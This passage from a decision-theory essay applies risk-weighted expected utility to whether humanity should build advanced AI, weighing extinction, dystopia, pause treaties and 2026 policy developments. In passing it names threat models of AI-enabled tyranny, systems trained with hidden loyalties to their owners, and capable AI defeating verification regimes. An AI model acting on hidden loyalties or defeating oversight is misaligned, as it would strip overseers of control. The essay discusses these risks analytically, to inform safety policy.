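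The expected utility of not building is 0.10 × 100 + 0.80 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × (−100) = 16. For REU, start from the worst outcome, −100. There is a 98% chance of doing at least as well as extinction, which is 100 units better, a 90% chance of at least a world like today's, 10 units better again, and a 10% chance of flourishing, a further 90. With k = 2, the value of not building is therefore

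−100 + 0.98² × 100 + 0.90² × 10 + 0.10² × 90 = −100 + 96.04 + 8.1 + 0.9 = 5.04

and the value of building on the hopeful view is

−100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.80² × 10 + 0.70² × 90 = −100 + 90.25 + 6.4 + 44.1 = 40.75.

When k is a whole number, there is an easy way to picture these sums. Imagine drawing a future at random k times and having to live in the worst one drawn. The REU is the average result. Here are the values for several levels of caution:

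| k | Not building | Hopeful | Gloomy | Protective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 16 | 66 | 36 | 70 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 40.8 | −1.7 | 48.5 |
| 2.6 | 2.7 | 28.7 | −17.0 | 38.6 |
| 5 | −3.7 | −4.2 | −52.0 | 13.5 |
| 10 | −14.8 | −36.5 | −80.2 | −5.9 |

An expected-utility maximiser would build advanced AI under all three views. Under the gloomy view, not building becomes the better choice once k, the degree of caution, reaches about 1.7, well below the 2.6 or so that Buchak treats as the limit of reasonable caution. Under the hopeful view, this happens only at about 4.9, far above her limit. Under the protective view, building is better at every k, although it more than doubles the risk of extinction.

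### Why the gloomy verdict flips

We can split the gloomy comparison into parts, as we did with the donation in Pettigrew's model. At k = 2, the better chance of flourishing adds 21.6 units. Most of the harm comes from the lower chance of escaping dystopia, which subtracts 23.8 units. The lower chance of doing better than extinction subtracts another 4.5.

Suppose the gloomy person now decides that building would leave the probability of dystopia at 2%, and moves the other 13 percentage points to extinction, raising its probability to 38%. Building is then worth 22.1 at k = 2 and 12.4 at k = 2.6, well above the value of not building. A person who is about as cautious as Buchak allows would accept this 38% chance of extinction, although she refused a 25% chance when the probability of dystopia was 15%.

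This result depends on valuing a world like today's at only a tenth as much as a flourishing one. If it were worth half as much, the person who expects 38% extinction would refuse to build at k = 2, and the hopeful verdict would change at k = 2.8 instead of 4.9.

The verdict also depends on how bad dystopia is. If its utility were −1,000, making it ten times as bad as flourishing is good, the verdict on the hopeful view would turn against building at a k of only 1.6, and on the gloomy view even an expected-utility maximiser would refuse to build. On the protective view, building would still be the better choice at every k.

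### What very strong aversion amounts to

As k grows, the choice comes to depend only on whether building AI makes the worst outcome more or less likely. The proof assumes a power risk function, a finite list of outcomes, and the same worst outcome for both options.

Call the utility of the worst outcome w, the next worst v and the best m. Let d be the probability of the worst outcome under some option. Every improvement over w requires escaping the worst outcome, so no improvement can have a weight above (1 − d)^k. The first improvement, from w to v, has exactly that weight. The option's REU therefore lies between two limits:

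w + (1 − d)^k × (v − w) ≤ REU ≤ w + (1 − d)^k × (m − w)

Now take two options, A and B, with probabilities a and b of the worst outcome, where a is smaller. A's lower limit is above B's upper limit, so that A must win, once

((1 − a)/(1 − b))^k > (m − w)/(v − w)

The fraction on the left is greater than 1, so its kth power grows without limit as k rises, while the right-hand side stays fixed. A large enough k therefore guarantees that A wins, whatever the probabilities of the other outcomes.

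In the example, the right-hand side is 200/100 = 2. If the chance of dystopia is 2% without AI and 5% with it, any k above about 22 guarantees that not building ranks higher. The ranking switches at a much lower value, k = 4.9, because flourishing has only a 70% chance and 0.7^k shrinks quickly as k grows.

If both options give dystopia the same probability, the next worst outcome breaks the tie. That happens with the 2% dystopia and 38% extinction just described, where not building takes the lead at k = 4.1 because it makes extinction less likely. (Maximin would call any two of these options equal, since dystopia is possible under all of them.)

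The proof concerns extreme caution, so we should check how far a reasonable person moves in this direction. Start from the hopeful view and shift one percentage point from flourishing to either extinction or dystopia:

| k | Cost of one more point of extinction | Cost of one more point of dystopia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
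| 5 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 14 |

At Buchak's limit, then, a point of dystopia counts as much as 2.6 points of extinction, a fairly mild increase from 2 for someone who is neutral about risk. Reasonable caution makes dystopia relatively more important, but a large enough difference in extinction risk can still decide the matter, and only someone much more cautious would nearly ignore extinction.

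The result also depends on the shape of the risk function. The person who puts 67% of the weight on the worst 1% of outcomes and spreads the rest evenly would build on all three views. Every option in the table has at least a 1% chance of dystopia, so the worst 1% is equally bad whatever she does, and she ranks the options as an expected-utility maximiser would. But if not building carried no chance of dystopia, and its 2% went to extinction instead, she would refuse to build on all three views, including the protective one. Her choice depends heavily on whether a world without AI has any chance of dystopia, and hardly at all on whether AI raises that chance from 2% to 15%.

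### If the dystopia is better than extinction

Suppose the dystopia is a permanent tyranny over contented subjects, with a utility of 5, between extinction and a world like today's. Extinction is now the worst outcome, and the tyranny gives the ranking an extra step just above it. For not building at k = 2, the sum becomes

0.92² × 5 + 0.90² × 5 + 0.10² × 90 = 4.2 + 4.1 + 0.9 = 9.2.

On the gloomy view, building is worth 27.1, where before it was worth −1.7. The table gives the value of k above which not building wins:

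| Utility of dystopia | Hopeful | Gloomy | Protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (better than extinction) | 10.2 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| −100 | 4.9 | 1.7 | never |
| −1,000 | 1.6 | always | never |

Under all three views, everyone within Buchak's limit would now build. But even under the protective view, a sufficiently cautious person beyond that limit would refuse, because building raises the chance of what is now the worst outcome from 8% to 19%. Two equally cautious people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to build if only one of them thinks a comfortable tyranny is worse than extinction.

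### Does the rest of the universe count?

So far we have evaluated the choice as if nothing else had any value. A utilitarian who cares about the total value of the universe should also count the value and suffering that exist elsewhere, and doing so can undo the effect of caution.

The argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Expected utility and REU both respect dominance. REU never gives a higher probability a lower weight, so no amount of caution can justify a dominated option. In our example, no option dominates another. Building, on the hopeful view, gives a better chance of flourishing but a worse chance of escaping dystopia.

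In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) considers a gamble that saves two lives on heads and loses one life on tails. Compared with doing nothing, it gives a better chance of saving two lives but a worse chance of avoiding a death, so neither option dominates. If we are also uncertain how much value the world contains apart from the gamble, the gamble can affect whether we reach any given total, x, in two ways. It helps us reach x if the coin lands heads and the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives. It stops us if the coin lands tails and the rest of the world would have reached x with less than one life to spare. The first range is twice as wide, so if totals near x are all about equally likely, the gamble raises the chance of reaching x. If the same holds for every x, the gamble dominates.

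This requires the background uncertainty to be wide enough and the probability of extreme totals to fall off no faster than exponentially. The amount of uncertainty required is surprisingly small. Tarsney considers a bell-like distribution with exponential tails and a 95% range of ±500 lives, and a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. The gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving two is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. So even a cautious person must take almost every gamble of this kind that has the higher expected value.

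Applying the same distribution to the AI example gives these thresholds:

- on the hopeful view, building dominates once the 95% range for the rest of the universe is wider than about ±113 units;
- on the gloomy view, it dominates once the range is wider than about ±357.

Someone who is uncertain about the value of the rest of the universe by 400 units, four times the value of flourishing, should build AI even on the gloomy view, whatever her k. This is because dystopia on Earth is no longer the worst outcome. The worst outcomes are now those in which the rest of the universe is terrible, and these are possible whether or not we build AI.

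The argument for hastening extinction is also vulnerable. With Pettigrew's utilities and probabilities, preventing extinction dominates doing nothing once the 95% range is wider than about ±65% of the value of his long happy future. Tarsney shows that background uncertainty does much less to support long shots, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff must outweigh a likely cost. But in Pettigrew's model the cost is also improbable, and even less likely than the benefit.

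### How much background is there?

If the gamble concerns a few lives, the background uncertainty can include humanity's entire future. The AI decision is about that future, so its background uncertainty has to come from elsewhere, such as other civilisations. If we are alone in the universe, there may be far too little of it to make building dominate. If there are many civilisations, and we have no idea whether their lives are good or terrible, it could easily exceed ±357 units.

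The calculation also assumes that how things go elsewhere in the universe is unrelated to how they go on Earth. This is doubtful for some of the mechanisms behind dystopia. If software can suffer and misery makes it work harder, digital workers may be miserable across the universe, and a dystopia on Earth would tend to coincide with terrible conditions elsewhere. Dystopia would then move back towards the bottom of the ranking.

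Many people will feel that distant aliens have no bearing on whether to build AI. Tarsney agrees that the idea that background uncertainty affects what a person should do seems implausible at first, but he defends the idea. People who care only about what happens to humanity can ignore the background. Ignoring it would be harder to justify for a consequentialist who cares about total value, as Pettigrew's longtermists do.

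Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's REU theory is by its nature about whole worlds, although the case for it rests on small, isolated gambles such as Allais's. They find that one natural way of placing these gambles in the context of a person's whole life and world makes Buchak's model risk-seeking. So a defender of REU who evaluates the AI decision on its own has to explain why it should be described in isolation.

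Tarsney goes further and proposes that rational choice permits any option that no other option dominates. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this absurd because it leaves the choice between many pairs of options undefined, and would use dominance only where expected values fail. This is a reasonable objection to the full theory, but the conclusion about AI needs only the weaker principle that nobody should choose a dominated option, which hardly anyone disputes.

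### One gamble or many?

A second challenge to caution is that people face many choices, not just one. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall is below 0.5%.

REU with k = 2 gives the same answer as he does. It values a single bet at −25, but Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, calculates that it values the hundred bets at over $4,000 and that even a series of three is worth accepting. Thoma thinks this is a serious problem for REU. People make risky choices all their lives, so a person who wants to carry out the best overall plan should usually take each bet with the higher expected value. REU then gives nearly the same advice as the theory it was supposed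 to replace. Its defenders could let people consider each choice separately, but a person's caution would then depend on how she grouped her choices, and the risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao extends the argument to moral decisions and to choices that differ from one another. If the series is long enough and the risks are independent, everyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer always maximising expected value. This is because the expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of that number.

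But Zhao accepts an exception for a choice whose stakes far outweigh those of all the others combined, and the decision to build advanced AI is a very clear example. No number of good decisions about hospitals or roads would compensate for a permanent dystopia. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson lists four types of case in which cautious theories still disagree with expected value: high-stakes choices, choices near the end of the series, choices between options with equal expected value, and cases involving certain risk-averse attitudes.

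The long-run argument is also hard to apply to AI because extinction or a permanent tyranny would end the series of bets, whereas Samuelson's colleague can lose the first bet and still play the other ninety-nine. Dividing the AI decision into many smaller ones doesn't help, since the risks accumulate. If a society makes twenty decisions about whether to train a more powerful system, each with an independent 1% chance of permanent dystopia, the overall chance is 18%.

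The argument also assumes that people should stick to the plan that looked best at the start, even when they would now prefer something else, a principle philosophers call resolute choice. Zhao defends it by arguing that someone who reconsiders every choice separately can end up with a series of choices she likes much less. Wilkinson calls the principle somewhat controversial. Stefánsson (2018) examines an influential argument that refusing a bet like Samuelson's is irrational and finds that it depends on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion should doubt.

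Another version of Zhao's argument evaluates a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it. One could try to apply this to AI by imagining two isolated civilisations that both face the gloomy odds and whose outcomes are independent. With k = 2, the total value is 15.9 if both build and 12.5 if neither does, so a cautious person who would refuse to build in a single civilisation would prefer that both build. At k = 2.6 she would still prefer that neither does, so adding a second civilisation does not always change her preference.

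If the civilisations succeed or fail together, for example because alignment is equally hard everywhere, the two gambles amount to one gamble with twice the stakes, and REU gives the same answer as for one. Zhao similarly argues that a hundred bets on the same coin toss are no more attractive than a single bet. Whether other civilisations make a difference therefore depends on how closely their outcomes are linked. We know very little about this, and the effect of background uncertainty also depended on something we know very little about.

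The long-run argument is a good reason to be less cautious about most of the choices people make, but it carries little weight for a single, irreversible decision about humanity's entire future.

### If there is no worst outcome

The example assigns fixed utilities to the best and worst futures. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the value of the future may have no upper or lower limit, and that the probabilities of extremely good and bad futures may fall so slowly that the future's expected value doesn't exist.

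A simple distribution with this property has the probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)), where v is the total value. It looks like an ordinary bell curve centred on zero. To find its expected value, we multiply each possible value by its density and add up the results. The positive half adds up to infinity and the negative half to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined. Although the curve is symmetric, we can't cancel the two halves to get zero, because the sum depends on the order in which we add the terms.

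Wilkinson supports the argument with a model of the distant future. Life spreads to separate regions of space, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect the others. Each region may die out or settle a new one. If settling is at least as likely as dying out, the total amount of life has no upper limit, and very large totals are too probable for the expected total to be finite. The average life in these regions may be good or bad, so the distribution of total value has thick tails on both sides. Wilkinson calls the model very speculative and grants that endless growth may be physically impossible. But he argues that we don't know this, and that even a small probability that the model is right leaves the overall expected value undefined. Expected value theory then couldn't rank any option above any other.

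One way out is to use a risk-sensitive rule. Wilkinson (2022), an earlier working paper with the same title, presented this as a surprising argument for risk aversion in moral decisions. The published version discusses the idea without endorsing it, and instead extends expected value theory to compare such options.

The argument is weaker than it sounds for the kind of caution at issue here. Suppose the chance of a future better than some large value v is about c/v, and the chance of one worse than −v is about the same. A power risk function gives the improbable gains a weight of (c/v)^k, so their total contribution is finite for any k above 1. It gives the improbable losses a weight of about k × c/v, so their total contribution is still infinite. A risk-averse person therefore assigns every option a value of minus infinity, so she can't rank them either. To get a finite answer, she would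 need a risk function that also gives extreme losses less weight than their probability, which is the opposite of the attitude that makes people worry about dystopia.

She could instead compare the options while ignoring all futures worse than some cutoff, then keep lowering the cutoff. For any k above 1, the option with the smaller chance of extremely bad futures eventually ranks higher. Strong aversion led to the same rule in the four-outcome example, but here a k of 1.01 is enough. If life needs AI to spread across many galaxies, building it probably raises the chance of both extremely good and extremely bad futures, and even a slightly cautious person would refuse to build it. If life will spread anyway and AI would make the worst forms of that spread less likely, she would build it.

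This gives little practical guidance, because the answer depends on futures larger than any size we name, and we have no evidence about those. Thick tails also strengthen Tarsney's argument if they belong to parts of the universe that we can't affect. Stochastic dominance doesn't require an expected value to exist, and Tarsney illustrates his two-lives gamble with a background of this type. Thick tails in humanity's own future can't serve as background in the same way, because the decision about AI may change them.

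## The risks of holding back, and the choices in between

The worked example dropped the assumption that not building AI is safe, and gave a world without it an 8% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of dystopia. On the gloomy view at k = 2, not building is worth 5.0 and building −1.7. If we raise the risk of extinction without AI, and lower the chance of a world like today's to match, building becomes the better choice only when extinction reaches about 60%. If we raise the risk of dystopia instead, the threshold is 5.2%. (If a world like today's is worth half as much as flourishing, the thresholds are 63% and 15%.) So for someone this cautious, the risk that holding back leads to lasting tyranny matters much more than the risk that it leaves us exposed to pandemics and nuclear war.

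### Dangers that AI might remove

Almost all the extinction risk in a world without AI comes from people. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. For human-made dangers, it uses a much-cited figure of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

Bostrom expects this risk to rise as other powerful technologies arrive. An aligned superintelligence could lower it by advising governments on the consequences of major decisions, helping them avoid wars and countering new biological weapons. But AI would also create some of these dangers. Bostrom notes that systems just short of full human ability could help people make deadlier weapons or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war. A world that stopped at that stage would face those dangers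 without the more capable AI that might contain them. Since quite capable AI already exists, holding back now means stopping partway, which may be riskier than never having started.

### Does faster growth make survival more likely?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually want technology to advance faster. In their basic model, each level of technology carries some annual risk of catastrophe. Faster progress means fewer years at each level, so less risk accumulates. If a stretch of development carries an annual risk of 0.1% and takes 200 years, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving it. At double the speed the chance is 90%, and at half the speed it is 67%. But if the danger never ends, humanity eventually dies out at any speed.

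They think the danger might end because richer societies pay more for safety, as in Jones's models. Risk therefore rises while people are poor enough to accept it and falls later. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature of utility is above 1. In Jones's work, curvature in that range counted against gambling on AI, but here it favours faster growth.

The effect is small in their own illustration. With a curvature of 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. AI that provided that leap and nothing else would improve our chances only if its risk of causing extinction was below about 1.1%. If it removed all the remaining danger at once, the limit would be 35%.

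The argument works best for dangers that come from living with a technology. Nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation in any year that they exist, so it helps to reach a safer era sooner. Misaligned superintelligence is more like a dangerous experiment, which doesn't become safer because we do it ten years earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous for risks of this kind, and that complete stagnation would then be the safest path. (If existing technology carries a lasting risk, stagnation makes catastrophe certain.)

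They also assume that all technologies speed up together and that governments choose safety policies well. Someone could consistently want faster progress on vaccines and slower progress on AI. Only extinction and equally complete losses of welfare count as catastrophes in the model, so it doesn't show whether growth makes dystopia more or less likely.

### Could a ban lead to tyranny?

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, and several of them lead towards tyranny. Enforcing a ban might require a strong control apparatus, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to armies, with less democratic oversight and a higher risk of a coup. If only some countries stopped, the technology would pass to the least cooperative ones. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic,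 similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Tight global enforcement would prevent that, but Bostrom thinks it would risk global tyranny.

How much control would enforcement need? A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mostly targets specialised chips. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of them, and few companies make them. The treaty would:

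- prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is slightly below the scale of many recent models;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and leave smaller ones alone;
- ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI, and nobody would need to inspect ordinary laptops or read private messages. This is a good reply to the claim that a ban requires mass surveillance, but it becomes weaker over time because better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous system needs 4,000 chips today and that number halves every year. After eight years, 16 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to search much smaller premises. To try to prevent this, the treaty also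 restricts research, with interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. Restricting research is more intrusive than counting chips, and under a permanent ban it would have to continue indefinitely.

More capable AI would also make enforcement harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that highly capable AI can't defeat. This is a reason to stop early, while light enforcement still works. Bostrom instead recommends moving quickly towards human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends partly on whether we worry more about misalignment or about the powers needed to enforce the pause.

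Racing ahead concentrates power too. Davidson roughly estimates that AI makes a coup in the United States about five times as likely. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but judge that the current path creates more. They may well be right, since a permanent tyranny seems to need obedient AI, and a government that enforced a ban on everyone, including itself, wouldn't have it, though a ban that exempted the enforcer would be the most dangerous arrangement.

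Suppose that a tenth of lasting tyrannies would be dystopias and the rest would be comfortable, with a utility of 5. On the gloomy view at k = 2, building would become the better choice only if a ban added about a 24% chance of lasting tyranny. That seems more risk than a treaty to count chips would create, though perhaps not more than a world government with unlimited powers of search would.

### Working against the worst futures directly

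Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it raises the chance of a happy or middling future than if it raises the chance of extinction. The work is also likely to help people alive today. The main weakness of this approach is that threats such as totalitarianism can return, so one success may not be enough.

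This kind of work doesn't depend on settling whether to build AI. To see how caution affects its importance, take the hopeful view and compare two programmes that each add 5 to the expected utility of building. An anti-extinction programme moves 5 percentage points from extinction to flourishing. An anti-dystopia programme moves 2.5 points from dystopia to flourishing, which is twice as large an improvement per point. At k = 2, the anti-extinction programme makes building worth

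−100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.85² × 10 + 0.75² × 90 = 48.1

and the anti-dystopia programme makes it worth

−100 + 0.975² × 100 + 0.825² × 10 + 0.725² × 90 = 49.2.

Without either programme the value was 40.75, so the gains are about 7.4 and 8.4. Here are the gains at other levels of caution:

| k | Anti-extinction programme | Anti-dystopia programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | +5.0 | +5.0 |
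| 2 | +7.4 | +8.4 |
| 2.6 | +8.0 | +10.0 |
| 5 | +7.4 | +14.2 |

Everyone in the first three rows would build AI on the hopeful view with or without these programmes, but the cautious ones would put the anti-dystopia programme first. Their preference is fairly weak. At k = 2, they would switch to the anti-extinction programme if the anti-dystopia programme were more than about 13% less effective than expected. At k = 2.6, the threshold is about 20%. MacAskill and others suspect that s-risks are hard to reduce, so reasonable caution alone may not be enough to make reducing them the priority.

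On the gloomy view, the choice of programme can determine whether building is better than not building. At k = 2, the anti-dystopia programme raises the value of building from −1.7 to 5.3, just above the 5.0 for not building. The anti-extinction programme raises it only to 3.7.

Work to prevent the worst outcomes of AI targets their specific causes. To prevent tyranny, governments could require military AI to obey the law instead of one person, and companies could let outsiders check their systems for hidden loyalties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legally requiring AI companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He aims to check safety practices in general, but these evaluators would also be well placed to notice a system trained to serve its owner. To prevent mass suffering, researchers can study which programs might be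 able to suffer, how to make threats between AI systems less useful, and which fallback goals would be safe.

### Where this conflicts with preventing extinction

Much of this work also makes extinction less likely, or at least no more likely. One conflict arises from alignment research, if it turns some extinctions into near misses. Suppose that it lowers the risk of extinction by 5 points on the hopeful view, but that some of this probability goes to dystopia instead of flourishing. The research does harm overall if the share that goes to dystopia is too large:

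| | Largest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| k = 1 | 50% |
| k = 2 | 44% |
| k = 2.6 | 40% |
| k = 2, with dystopia ten times as bad | 7% |

The limit depends heavily on how bad dystopia is and barely on risk aversion. Someone who thinks dystopia is about as bad as flourishing is good has little reason to oppose alignment research on these grounds, even if she is as risk-averse as Buchak's limit allows. If she thinks dystopia is far worse than that, she should look closely at which alignment methods could lead to it if they fail.

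Putting all advanced AI in a single well-guarded project could end a dangerous race and keep the technology from terrorists, but it would also give whoever ran the project an excellent opportunity to seize power. A person who cares only about extinction might accept such a project, while a person who fears permanent tyranny would want several groups to hold a veto, even if this slowed the response to an emergency.

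### Should cautious people wait?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that REU can imply that a cautious person should favour not waiting, even if she might gain a useful new option by waiting. They imagine two planets, ours and another. There is a 30% chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia and a 70% chance that every one becomes a utopia. A utopia has a utility of 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0.

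With the risk function r(x) = x², a civilisation on one planet is worth −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2. This is slightly worse than an empty planet, so a person with this risk function would choose extinction here. She would also prevent civilisation on the other planet if she could. She can't yet, but there is an even chance that future technology will let her.

If humanity dies out now, the other planet is left to its fate, which is worth −2. If humanity waits, there is a 50% chance that both planets end up empty, a 15% chance that the other planet becomes a dystopia and a 35% chance that it becomes a utopia. This is worth

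−100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5.

So she prefers acting now, even though waiting might let her do exactly what she wants. Waiting halves the chance of utopia, from 70% to 35%, which cuts its weight by three-quarters, from 49% to about 12%. It also halves the chance of dystopia, but the weight of dystopia falls by less than half, from 51% to about 28%.

The effect appears only at moderate levels of caution, with k between about 1.9 and 3.3. Below that range she would want both civilisations to exist, and above it she would prefer to wait. The effect also depends on her being unable to commit in advance to leaving the other planet alone. If she could, waiting would be worth −2, the same as acting now.

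A similar problem arises for AI. Suppose AI will be built unless a ban succeeds, and the ban has a 50% chance of success. On the gloomy view, the probabilities are then 30% flourishing, 45% a world like today's, 16.5% extinction and 8.5% dystopia. At k = 2, this prospect is worth −2.6, which is less than the −1.7 for building with certainty. A person who wants the ban to succeed would therefore rather it had no chance than an even chance. She wants someone to attempt it only if its chance of success is above about 61%. At k = 2.6, that threshold drops to about 6%.

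This is hard to accept, and it counts against REU more than against attempting a ban. Expected utility rules it out through the independence condition. But even under REU, a delay that only makes AI safer, by turning some dystopias into flourishing futures, raises the value of building for any k. The problem arises when the new option would replace both the best and the worst outcomes with something in between.

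*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. For someone with a k of about 2, the value of those tools depends on how people would use them. Slowing down to finish safety work is clearly valuable, but merely having the option to stop for good might not be.

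### Slowing down in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model for at least six weeks, until January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No safety incident prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

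It does much less to delay dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Using the same group's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

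If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth with each year of safety work, as in the example based on Bostrom's timing model, two or three extra days would lower it by about 0.04 percentage points, 126 days by 1.8 points, and two years by 9.5 points. This calculation understates the value of Anthropic's delay if the company uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses it would otherwise have left in place. The delay also has almost none of the disadvantages on Bostrom's list. He considers a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends when competitors catch up.

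*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI capable of overthrowing the government. It would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had set rules for it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill therefore takes an intermediate option for weaker systems but rules out ever building most of what we have called advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

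Even if it passed, an American ban would not by itself produce the "not building" row of the worked example. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The bill makes it national policy to seek international agreements, and most of its effect on the long-term future would depend on whether that worked. Whether the ban covered the armed forces would also matter a great deal to someone who fears tyranny.

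Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he wants to slow down enough to build it safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. His plan allows for a long delay without assuming that China will cooperate, and it lets a cautious person avoid choosing now between building advanced AI and never building it. It depends on being able to tell, before the lead runs out, whether the negotiations have failed.

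## Aversion to making no difference and to unknown odds

So far, caution has meant giving extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out. People who call themselves risk-averse often mean instead that they dislike the risk that their own efforts will achieve nothing or do harm, or that they dislike acting when nobody knows the odds. Either attitude can lead to the opposite choice from caution about how the world turns out.

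### When making the world safer looks too risky

Difference-making risk aversion is aversion to the risk that one's own action will have no effect or do harm. To apply it, we compare each option with doing nothing in every possible circumstance, then apply a cautious rule to the differences rather than to the resulting worlds.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a safety programme would lower it to 8%. The programme might also backfire, for example if its published research helped a careless developer. Let survival be worth 100 and catastrophe 0:

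| Probability | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | survival | survival | 0 |
| 7% | catastrophe | catastrophe | 0 |
| 3% | catastrophe | survival | +100 |
| 1% | survival | catastrophe | −100 |

A person with k = 2 who is cautious about the world values it at 0.90² × 100 = 81 without the programme and 0.92² × 100 = 84.6 with it. The gain of 3.6 is larger than the 2 units that expected utility gives, so caution strengthens the case for the programme. If she applies the same rule to the difference she makes, the programme is worth

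−100 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.03² × 100 = −1.9.

Doing nothing makes a difference of 0, so she rejects a programme that would remove a fifth of the risk. Anyone with k above about 1.25 would reject it too.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this attitude can't be pure benevolence, which it defines as preferring one thing to another exactly when it is better. The programme stochastically dominates doing nothing, because it raises the chance of survival and changes nothing else of value. The paper's own example involves no risk of doing harm. If nobody acts, a coin toss will make the world worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One act would add 10 either way. Another would add nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, which gives the world better odds overall. Someone averse to making no difference may still choose the act that is certain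 to add something. With k = 2, she would choose it unless the other act added more than 40 on tails.

Groups of such people can do worse still. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both people choose them, exactly one will succeed, saving four lives for certain and doing no harm. But with k = 2, each person values a risky project at only one life, and so prefers the safe one as long as its harm is equivalent to less than one death. If each safe project's harm is equivalent to 0.9 deaths, the two together do as much good as saving 2.2 lives. Talking to each other wouldn't help, since each would still prefer the safe project whatever the other did. If both cared about the total instead, each would choose the risky project on learning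 that the other had.

Research on AI safety has a similar structure when many funders each support a small part of it. Suppose a hundred donors can each buy either one unit of benefit for certain or a 10% chance of 20 units. With k = 2, each donor values the chance at 0.2 units and takes the certain benefit, so together they produce 100 units. If they all took the chance, and the projects succeeded or failed independently, they would produce 200 units on average and have about a 98% chance of producing at least 100.

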